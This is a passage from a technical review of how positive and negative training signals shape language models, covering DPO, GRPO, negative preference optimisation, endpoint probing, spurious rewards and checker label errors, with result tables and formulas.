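With the same preferred examples, changing the rejected examples moved the score by more than 20 points. Pan and colleagues saw a change of only 2.9 points, but they tested a much narrower range of quality. Their "high" answers were still clearly worse than the best ones, and the worst of five answers is much less extreme than the worst of 400. The results agree within the range both groups covered, and they fit Geng and colleagues' finding that a wider gap stops helping beyond a certain point.

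It is less clear why the very worst answers do harm. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the pairs of extremes had the lowest training loss but not the best scores. The answers in such pairs may be so easy to tell apart that the model learns only to avoid obvious failures. Squeezing could also explain the harm if the worst answers are improbable, but a low-reward answer is not necessarily improbable. Tracking the probabilities of these answers during training could test both explanations.

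### Random wrong options in medical questions

Sometimes the available rejected examples are arbitrary wrong answers. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) trained three models on medical exam questions. The preferred example was the text of the correct option, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the three incorrect options. The models then answered new questions without seeing any options. Their answers were scored by exact match, which is the share that reproduce the correct text, and by Token-F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

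| Model | Exact match: untrained | Exact match: fine-tuning | Exact match: DPO | Token-F1: fine-tuning | Token-F1: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 | 13.4 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 12.4 | 11.3 |

DPO scored lower than plain fine-tuning on exact match for the two stronger models and higher for Llama, which started weakest. Tanna and Jindal conclude that random wrong answers help a model that is still uncertain but are of little use to a stronger one, which needs to learn to avoid near misses such as the wrong drug from the right class.

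That explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, one DPO run each and 500 test questions. On exact match, DPO beat all three untrained models, so by that measure the random wrong options hurt only relative to fine-tuning. But on token-F1, DPO took Qwen below its untrained score of 12.6, and DPO's advantage over fine-tuning on Llama disappeared. Training the same models with near-miss options as the rejected examples would test the explanation directly.

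### Imitating wrong solutions

A wrong solution can also serve as a positive example. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) took long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and made two training sets of 19,000 from the same problems, one with only correct final answers and one with only incorrect ones. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B-Base gave these scores on two years of the AIME competition.

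| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions | 52.8 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuned on incorrect solutions | 41.7 | 34.0 |

Training on the incorrect solutions gave about three-quarters of the improvement. This shows that failed attempts by a strong model contain much worth copying, such as checking a result or trying another method. It provides no evidence that penalties work, because every update in this experiment was positive. The comparison model had never learned to write such long solutions, so much of the gain in both runs probably comes from learning that style.

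Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, report the stronger result that wrong solutions can be better to imitate than correct ones. They fine-tuned five models on maths solutions from Qwen3-8B and tested them on maths and general reasoning. The table gives average scores after training on correct and on incorrect solutions.

| Model | Maths: correct | Maths: incorrect | General: correct | General: incorrect |
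|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

On general reasoning, training on incorrect solutions gave scores 12 points higher on average. Tian and colleagues argue that incorrect solutions are more varied, so the model is less likely to overfit to one way of solving maths problems. As evidence, they found that the training loss fell more slowly on incorrect solutions and that the resulting model had higher entropy.

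The errors themselves may not have helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the 3,660 wrong maths solutions by type of error and put 71% in a category called "Evaluation System", compared with 5% for logical errors and under 1% for calculation errors. If that category means a mismatch with the grader, many of these solutions may have been correct. When the researchers trained on MMLU questions instead, only 23% of the wrong solutions fell into this category, and the advantage on unfamiliar tasks shrank to 1 to 2 points.

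The general tests may also partly measure whether a model gives its answer in the expected format. Untrained Llama3.1-8B scored 66.5 on MMLU but 0.5 on the harder MMLU-Pro, a drop too large for difficulty alone to explain. The difficulty of the training problems is another possible cause, since a teacher fails mostly on harder problems.

Both papers suggest that penalising a whole solution does some harm because it also penalises the useful steps. In on-policy training with a mean baseline, this harm is often small. A step that appears equally often in correct and incorrect attempts receives equal total weight in each direction, so the updates largely cancel. The harm is greater for steps that are more common in failures, which Yang and colleagues observed include self-checking and error correction. Their method uses two judge models to look for correct steps in failed solutions, then weakens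 or reverses the penalty on those steps.

### Does a rejection carry more information?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that training should concentrate on what people reject. The title refers to the idea of improving something by removing what is bad. The paper contains no experiments, and its argument has four premises:

- **Preferences have no complete description.** What makes an answer better depends on the reader and the situation, and qualities such as detail and clarity affect one another.
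- **Errors are separate and checkable.** A false statement or a safety violation is wrong whatever else the answer contains, so people could in principle list what to avoid.
- **Prohibitions add up.** Each one removes part of the space of possible answers, and a new one never reopens what an earlier one closed.
- **The pretrained model supplies the rest.** Once training has removed the bad answers, the model's remaining probability falls mostly on good ones.

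From these premises, Cheng concludes that a rejection carries more information than an approval, because it rules out a whole region of answers while an approval only hints at one good answer. Cheng cites Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of confirmations can prove. Cheng also offers the argument as an explanation for sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users, since people comparing two answers sometimes prefer the more agreeable one.

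Popper's asymmetry concerns general claims, but a checker can confirm the answer to a particular maths problem as decisively as it can refute it. The less likely result is more informative. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, learning that an attempt was correct provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and learning that it was incorrect provides $\log_2(1/(1-p))$.

| Success rate | Information in "correct" | Information in "incorrect" |
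|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6.1 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |

On this measure, rejections are more informative only for a model that is usually right. Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles fit the first row, since correct attempts were enough to learn from but incorrect ones were not. The same result limits the fourth premise, because removing bad answers is enough when a model already finds good ones fairly often, as Zhu and colleagues' model did on MATH, but not when good answers are extremely rare.

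The third premise describes training least accurately. A penalty moves probability to other answers rather than deleting a region of answers, and penalising an unlikely wrong answer can make a more common wrong answer even likelier. Prohibitions can also conflict. When Razin and colleagues trained models on data that penalised one refusal in favour of another, the models began to comply with more unsafe requests.

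The evidence is mixed on whether errors are separate and checkable. Narrow faults such as repetition are, and Welleck and colleagues reduced repetition with targeted penalties, but the label "incorrect" on a long failed solution does not show which step was wrong. Xiao and colleagues also found in their experiments that the most clearly bad answers did not make the best rejected examples.

Some of the results Cheng cites also have other explanations. Zhu and colleagues' negative-only training roughly matched ordinary reinforcement learning at pass@1, but the on-policy identity predicts this match even if neither signal is richer. KTO is also a poor example, because its recommended weights never give undesirable answers more total weight than desirable ones.

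The argument also combines the distinction between relative and absolute judgements with the distinction between positive and negative updates. Asking "which is better?" produces a relative judgement and asking "what is wrong?" produces an absolute one, but either can lead to positive or negative updates. A preference pair already contains a rejected answer, and "this statement is true" is as checkable as "this statement is false". Sycophancy may be a good reason to replace vague comparisons with specific checks, but it does not show that the results of those checks should become penalties instead of rewards.

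Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and would use prohibitions only for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. This narrower proposal fits the data better. For example, Abdolmaleki and colleagues' robot improved a great deal when penalties were added to plenty of good examples.

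## Measuring what each side contributes during a training run

Researchers can train on both preferred and rejected examples as usual, stop at a checkpoint, and measure the direction in which each side is moving the model. They can separate the two sides because the gradient of a loss is the sum of the gradients of its parts. This gives a finer measurement than removing one side and scoring the finished model, since that score reflects thousands of steps and the removal changes how the other side acts in every later step.

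### Endpoint probing

Wang and colleagues call their version of this measurement endpoint probing. When training has finished, the final model answers a set of held-out prompts by always choosing its most likely next token. These answers, the endpoints, serve as the run's destination. For a checkpoint with parameters $\theta$, the endpoint loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{end}} \mid x')\right]$$

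measures how unlikely the endpoints $y_{\text{end}}$ still are for the held-out prompts $x'$. The score of a training loss $\mathcal{L}$ at that checkpoint is the inner product of two gradients:

$$\delta(\mathcal{L};\theta) = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the endpoint loss by about $\eta\delta$, so a positive score $\delta$ means the step moves the model towards its final answers. The scores of the positive and negative parts add up to the score of the full loss.

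To check the approximation, Wang and colleagues applied one gradient step to copies of DPO and PPO checkpoints and measured the actual change in endpoint loss. The squared correlation between the scores and the measured changes was close to 1. Wang and colleagues also prove that the approximation error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, although a score near zero can still have the wrong sign.

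The check covers plain gradient steps, but most of the training runs used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update. A score therefore describes the direction of the loss better than it describes the step the model took. The probed models were also fairly small, from 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. Because scores are measured against each run's own endpoint, a run that ends badly can still have positive scores throughout.

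### Negative preference optimisation

Endpoint probing can test whether penalties alone lead a model anywhere in particular. Wang and colleagues used a method from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data, such as private text. The simplest approach is a constant negative update on every example to be forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this often leaves the model writing gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, is the DPO loss without the preferred answer:

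$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The gradient of negative preference optimization (NPO) is an ordinary negative update multiplied by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.54 once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.013 once it has fallen by 50. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under a constant penalty, but only logarithmically under NPO.

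Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark built on the biographies of 200 invented authors. To forget 10% of the authors without losing its other abilities, the model needed positive updates on the data it was meant to keep, in addition to NPO's penalties. Giving these updates moderate weight even improved the forgetting. The researchers suggest that the positive updates preserve the model's language while the penalties remove specific facts.

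Wang and colleagues tested NPO without those positive updates, on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The score was positive at every checkpoint. This is partly built into the measurement, because only the penalties could have moved the model to its final answers. Still, the steady sign shows that the penalties did not keep changing direction. On the 3B model, the two gradients became closer to perpendicular during the 70 training steps, so the effect might not last in a longer run.

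### DPO: the two sides swap roles

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and probed it with two sets of prompts. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the preferred examples moved the model towards its final answers, and the rejected examples had no clear effect in that direction. On similar prompts from a different source, Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the preferred examples at first moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected examples moved it away. Late in training, these effects reversed.

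Qwen3-1.7B showed the same swap between steps 120 and 150. The swap also appeared when the researchers sampled the endpoints instead of always taking the most likely token.

Wang and colleagues suggest that penalizing rejected answers late in training helps DPO apply preferences to unfamiliar prompts. Squeezing could also contribute, because rejected answers are already unlikely by then. But squeezing should have a similar effect on familiar prompts, and the probe showed no effect there.

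Moving away from the endpoints isn't necessarily harmful. Wang and colleagues removed each side during the period when its score was negative. They removed the rejected examples for the first 3,000 steps on Pythia or 120 on Qwen, training on the preferred examples alone. To test removing the preferred examples, they took ordinary DPO checkpoints from step 6,000 on Pythia or 180 on Qwen and continued training on the rejected examples alone. Both changes lowered the win rate, which suggests that each side usefully restrains the other. However, they did not remove either side while its score was positive, so the tests don't show which side contributes more at either stage.

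### PPO and GRPO: the two sides offset each other

In PPO and GRPO, positive and negative updates kept the same roles. At the probed checkpoints, positive updates moved the models towards their final answers and negative updates moved them away. Each gradient was sizeable, but the two nearly cancelled. The pattern held for PPO on general instructions and for GRPO on function calling, simulated retail service and mathematics. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative updates as sustaining exploration by keeping alternative answers available.

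The full PPO score was slightly negative, which is odd because training normally makes the final model's answers more likely. The probe may leave out something that affects the model, such as AdamW's rescaling, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, or the steps between checkpoints.

The two sides' opposite signs are also surprising, because the on-policy identity implies that the signs should usually match when fresh answers are marked right or wrong.

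One possible cause is that, in the PPO runs, the models sampled their training answers only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. In the four-answer example, this rule leaves only the answers with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. Rewarding every sampled answer equally would then raise those two logits by 0.067 and 0.033 per unit step and lower the other two by 0.05 each. Positive updates therefore concentrate probability on the answers that were already likely, whatever the reward, and negative updates spread it out. Because the endpoints consist of the model's most likely tokens, this concentration counts as progress towards them.

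This may not explain every case. Two of the GRPO runs sampled at a temperature of 1.0, with no such cut-off mentioned. However, they divided each answer's update by its length, which also breaks the identity. Repeating the probe with randomly shuffled rewards would show how much of the opposition is related to correctness.

Fresh answers alone do not determine the pattern. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on fresh pairs from the current model, the two sides swapped roles much as they had with fixed data. They also tested distillation, in which a stronger model scores each token that a student writes. In distillation, the negative side moved the student towards its final answers throughout training, while the positive side moved it away from them late in training. Each of these results comes from a single run.

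### Weights that change during training

Wang and colleagues used the DPO findings to design a schedule that moves weight from the preferred to the rejected examples:

$$2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+}_{\text{DPO}} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}_{\text{DPO}},$$

where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and a constant value of 0.5 would give ordinary DPO. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary DPO won 72% of comparisons with the model before preference tuning, while several alternative schedules won 84–88%. On Llama3-8B, the figures were 67% and 70–78%.

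These gains are hard to reconcile with the removal tests. On Pythia, the selected schedule uses only preferred examples until step 2,500 and only rejected ones after step 6,500. The removal tests did something similar but lowered the win rate. Unlike those tests, the schedule doubles the weight on the remaining side and shifts gradually from preferred to rejected examples, and either difference could matter. The win rates are also not corrected for answer length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

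The evidence for schedules in reinforcement learning is weaker. Wang and colleagues kept the positive weight fixed and varied the negative weight. The best setting for mathematics reduced the negative weight by 10%, while the best setting for retail service raised it by up to 80% as more problems reached perfect scores. For function calling, the selected schedule never reduced it by more than 0.1%. A change that small is unlikely to have improved results, so the reported gain for function calling probably came from chance differences between runs.

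Other schedules also start with positive updates. *From Imitation to Discrimination* (2025) begins with only above-average answers and adds below-average ones later, on the grounds that mixed signals hinder learning early in training. FADE likewise shifts weight towards penalties when entropy falls. Tan and colleagues' warm-up applied penalties first and also improved on GRPO. No study has compared the two orders on the same model and task.

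### When penalties hold back correct answers

Wang and colleagues' probe measures movement towards a distant endpoint. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, instead measured how one GRPO update affects the correct attempts in the batch it trains on. For each question, they restarted from the same model, trained on eight attempts and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct ones.

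Some correct attempts barely gained probability, and others lost it. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. Removing the penalties often made the gains several times larger, although it made them smaller for some questions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

This measurement favours positive-only training because it covers only the attempts the model has just trained on. Raising the probability of those attempts is partly memorisation, whereas the on-policy identity concerns all correct answers, including those the model didn't sample. Positive-only training averaged 39.8 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1 for GRPO.

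Deng and colleagues estimated how much penalizing each token of a failed attempt holds back the correct attempts. The failures that did the most damage were nearly correct. In one, the model listed the primes below 30 correctly but left out 29 when it picked the odd ones. The estimates were high for words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the valid reasoning.

Weakening the penalty only on high-value tokens raised the average score for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.1 to 41.9. Weakening it on every token of the failed attempts lowered the average to 40.0, so the choice of tokens seems to matter. However, the gains are uncertain, because the largest, 2.4 points on Qwen2.5-3B, comes almost entirely from five more correct answers on one 40-problem test.

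In a follow-up, *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) estimated the same influence for tokens in correct and incorrect attempts. Both kinds of attempt contained some tokens that made the correct attempts more likely and others that made them less likely. The researchers kept only the most influential tokens and raised or lowered their weights in training by 10%.

| Training | 1.5B: most likely answer | 1.5B: pass@256 | 7B: most likely answer | 7B: pass@256 |
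|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.8 | 72.5 | 42.7 | 79.2 |
| More weight on tokens that help | 36.3 | 73.6 | 46.8 | 76.9 |
| More weight on tokens that hold back | 36.4 | 76.7 | 44.0 | 80.0 |

These are averages for Qwen2.5-Math models, over six benchmarks for the most likely answer and three for pass@256. For the 7B model, extra weight on helpful tokens improved the most likely answer but lowered pass@256. Holding back the sampled correct attempts leaves more probability for other solutions, which can help when a user can check many answers. This fits Wang and colleagues' exploration interpretation better than the probe does, because the probe did not measure diversity.

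### The cancellation hypothesis

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, compared every token's log-probability before and after a GRPO step. For nearly half of the tokens, it moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their attempt's advantage. Correct and incorrect attempts had similar shares of rising and falling tokens. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained on correct attempts alone, so it must come from interactions between correct and incorrect attempts.

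For a batch of $N$ tokens, the change in token $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,\langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big),$$

where $A_k$ is the advantage of token $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of its log-probability. The sum captures the influence of all the other tokens. Cheng and colleagues approximate it using the output layer alone, where the strongest interactions are between two occurrences of the same token that the model was unsure about. If the token had probabilities $a$ and $b$ in the two places, the strength is roughly proportional to $(1-a)(1-b)$. That is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001 when both are 0.99.

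They hypothesize that rewards and penalties cancel on text that successes and failures share, which leaves net credit on text more typical of successes. If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. The table shows the sum of these advantages for three phrases.

| Phrase appears in | Positive updates only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
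| All eight attempts | +3.46 | 0 |
| Both successes and three failures | +3.46 | +1.73 |
| Three failures only | 0 | −1.73 |

Positive-only training reinforces the first two phrases equally, while the full update distinguishes between them. Cheng and colleagues found that positive-only updates mainly made formatting and template words more likely, while more of GRPO's effect was on reasoning words. They also sampled 256 continuations with and without forcing each selected token. Tokens that GRPO made more likely led to success more often than tokens it made less likely, whichever kind of attempt they came from. Any update that raises the success rate should produce this result, so measuring what the penalties add requires a comparison with positive-only training.

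The on-policy identity also limits the claim when answers are sampled from the current model. If a phrase has no bearing on success, positive-only updates on it average out over many samples, because the model sometimes writes something else and training rewards that too. Cancelling these updates against rejected answers in the same batch removes the noise before the next step acts on it, but doesn't change the average update direction for the prompt.

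The batching experiments fit this explanation. Performance fell when the researchers put correct and incorrect attempts into separate updates, even though the answers were the same. They then tried keeping all attempts at a problem in one update and balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect attempts. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Attempts kept together | Balanced | Both changes |
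|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.9 | 42.3 | 40.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The large gain on the 7B model is measured against a run that collapsed. Balancing also discards some attempts and changes the mix of problems, so keeping attempts together is the cleaner test. Keeping them together improved all three models by 1 to 4 points.

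### Whether the accounts are compatible

Deng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues use essentially the same formula for how one token's update affects another. Suppose a token appears in one correct and one incorrect attempt with equal and opposite advantages, and has probability $a$ in the correct attempt and $b$ in the incorrect one. If the model's hidden states are about equally similar in both terms, the combined effect on the token in the correct attempt is proportional to

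$$(1-a)^2 - (1-a)(1-b) = (1-a)(b-a).$$

The updates cancel when the two probabilities are equal, as Cheng and colleagues describe. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, the result is −0.04, so the token becomes less likely in the correct attempt, as Deng and colleagues observed. This also agrees with *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which finds that penalties do more harm when the incorrect answer is unlikely or closely resembles a correct one.

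The findings are therefore compatible, but the accounts differ on what counts as a problem. *DaGRPO* (2025) also derives a near-zero update on shared tokens and treats it as a harmful conflict. A zero update makes sense for text that is equally common in successful and failed attempts, because the attempts provide no evidence for or against it. Harm is more likely when a valid step appears more often in failed attempts, or when the model assigns it a lower probability there.

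Wang and colleagues' results for PPO and GRPO are also consistent with this explanation. If truncated sampling pushes every sampled answer towards the model's most probable tokens, that push has opposite signs on the two sides and mostly cancels in the full update. The probe would then show strong opposition between the two sides even when the penalties do little to encourage exploration.

The practical advice still conflicts. Deng and colleagues weaken penalties on text that resembles correct reasoning, while Cheng and colleagues rely on those penalties to cancel the rewards on text that correct and incorrect attempts share. A direct test would apply the weaker penalties in two settings, one that keeps all attempts at a problem in the same update and one that splits them across updates. If incomplete cancellation causes most of the harm, weakening the penalties should help less when the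 attempts stay together.

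## Settings that can reverse a result

Two studies can run the same comparison of good and bad examples and still disagree because they used different learning rates, base models, checkers or tests. This can happen even when the two kinds of example are equally useful. Earlier sections showed that results can also depend on how old the answers are, how prompts are filtered and how difficulty is weighted.

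### Step size and tuning

Changing the weight on one side of the data usually changes the size of each training step. On fresh answers, weighting successes by $w_S$ and failures by $w_F$ gives an average step of $(w_S + w_F)\nabla p$. Raising $w_F$ from 1 to 3 while $w_S$ stays at 1 therefore doubles the average step, as doubling the learning rate would.

AdamW removes part of this difference by dividing by the gradient's size, but that size includes sampling noise. If noise makes up most of the gradient, a method with twice as much noise moves only about half as far in the useful direction at the same learning rate. A comparison at a single learning rate therefore can't show whether a method did better because of its balance of examples or because of its step size.

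Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight preference losses in the same way, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Four of the losses are pairwise and, like DPO, depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise and push the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately. The table shows win rates after tuning. ArenaHard is a set of difficult chat prompts, and win rates on it have margins of error of about 1.5 to 2 points.

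| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses score within three points of one another, but on ArenaHard, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one. With four losses of each type, that would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time (1 in 70). The researchers suggest that pointwise losses keep adjusting the model on pairs it already orders correctly, which uses up capacity it needs for harder pairs.

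ASFT shows that comparing losses without tuning them can be misleading. Its loss combines log-likelihood on the preferred answer with Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood penalty on the rejected one, using probabilities normalised for length. Adding and tuning $\beta$ raised its win rate on summaries by 43 points and its AlpacaEval score by 8. Without that tuning, the penalty would have seemed to cause the weaker results. Most of the gains other researchers report for modified DPO losses are much smaller.

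The same paper tested giving the preferred answer extra weight by adding a separate log-likelihood term for it. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, adding the term lowered ORPO's AlpacaEval score from 24.1 to 13.4 and ASFT's from 16.4 to 11.4. Cho and colleagues found that a similar term slightly improved DPO on IFEval, so the effect may depend on the benchmark, and perhaps on whether the model has already been fine-tuned on the same answers.

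The amount of fine-tuning before preference training can change how methods rank. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO when the starting model had seen only 3% of the fine-tuning data, but pairwise losses generally did better once it had seen more than 5%. Optimiser rankings can also depend on tuning. In *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* (2026), which compares optimisers on small matrix problems rather than language models, tuning each method's learning rate changed the ranking in nearly all of 19 settings.

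### What the base model can already do

Much of the evidence on correct and incorrect attempts comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can improve even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test, started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points with correct labels, 24.1 with deliberately wrong labels, and 21.4 with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with wrong labels and random rewards.

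Random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math's score partly because training makes it reason in Python code more often, although it can't run the code. About 65% of its answers used code before training and over 90% did afterwards, even with uninformative rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If these accuracies stayed the same, switching entirely to code would raise the score to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, so the switch can account for only about half of the gain from random rewards.

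The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average because the rewards are unrelated to the answers, but clipping can break this balance. Suppose a token has probability 0.85 and the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times that value. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops rewards from raising this token's probability. It does stop penalties from lowering the probability further once it falls below 0.68. Likely tokens can therefore receive a net push upwards. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to this bias, which strengthens behaviours the model learned in pretraining.

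Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards harm a more accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, instead blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model reproduced none. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards did not reliably improve it,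 and inverted rewards quickly made it worse.

Some of the apparent gain also comes from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models score much lower with the official chat template than without it, so training can raise the score just by adapting the model to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the small gain on LiveMathBench comes from formatting, because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

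Contamination can't explain all of the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also saw them on newly generated problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the developers switched to more task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, whichever checkpoint had written the answers. The quality of the sampled answers therefore can't explain all of the gains either, although it would in Chen and colleagues' account.

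These findings make a tie between positive-only and negative-only training hard to interpret. In Shao and colleagues' tests, training with random rewards brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about 71%. That is only a few points below the final scores of both methods in Zhu and colleagues' tests, although the prompts and sampling settings differed. If much of the improvement comes from bringing out habits the model already had, almost any stable training method would reach a similar score, and the tie would be weak evidence of what the model learns from mistakes. A useful control would penalise the same number of attempts as the negative-only run, but choose them at random.

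Models other than Qwen provide better evidence for negative-only training. *Mirage or Method?* reports that it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MATH500 score by 4.4 points, and Wu and colleagues found in their replication that random rewards do not help that model. The effect on Llama is real, but much smaller than the 12.5 points that Zhu and colleagues measured on Qwen.

Contamination could also affect the finding that penalties preserve diversity. If the base model's 97% pass@256 on MATH includes memorised solutions, negative-only training may be partly preserving those. AIME 2025 shows less sign of contamination, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete any of its problems when given the first 60% of the text, but it is a very small test.

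### Label errors

An inaccurate checker can contaminate one side of the data much more than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. The table shows 100 attempts with a similar error, where 10% of the correct answers are marked wrong.

| True success rate | Marked correct | Wrong answers among them | Marked incorrect | Correct answers among them |
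|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 0 | 82 | 2 (2.4%) |
| 80% | 72 | 0 | 28 | 8 (29%) |

Marking 10% of correct answers wrong leaves the positive examples clean, but the share of mislabelled answers among the negatives is about twelve times as high when the model succeeds 80% of the time as when it succeeds 20% of the time. At 80%, there are more correct answers to mislabel and fewer real mistakes to dilute them. Marking 10% of wrong answers correct has the opposite effect, with mislabelled answers making up 29% of the positive examples at 20% success and 2.4% at 80%.

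This suggests that negative-only training should suffer most when a strict checker grades a strong model. On fresh answers, however, the average update is the same whether training uses only the answers marked correct or only those marked incorrect. Rewarding the answers marked correct gives $0.9\,\nabla p$. Penalising the answers marked incorrect gives $\nabla p$ from the real mistakes minus $0.1\,\nabla p$ from the mislabelled correct answers, which is also $0.9\,\nabla p$. Both average updates are 10% smaller than they would be without the mislabelling, but they still point in the right direction.

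Negative-only training normally stops updating on a problem once the model always solves it. Because this checker marks some correct answers wrong, a group of eight correct attempts still contains at least one penalised answer 57% of the time, so the updates continue and add noise. If training reuses old answers, positive-only and negative-only training no longer give the same average update. A positive-only run then trains on clean data, while a negative-only run keeps lowering the probability of some correct answers.

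Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with both kinds of error. They combine the two rates into

$$J = 1 - \text{share of correct answers rejected} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}.$$

In their model, training improves accuracy when $J$ is positive, has no systematic effect when $J$ is zero, and lowers accuracy when $J$ is negative. The effect also reversed at zero in experiments where Qwen2.5-3B learned to write Python.

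The two errors are not interchangeable, though. With $J = 0.3$, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8% for a clean checker, as Gupta and Joshi report. GRPO's scaling may explain part of this. In Rad and colleagues' formula, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

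$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

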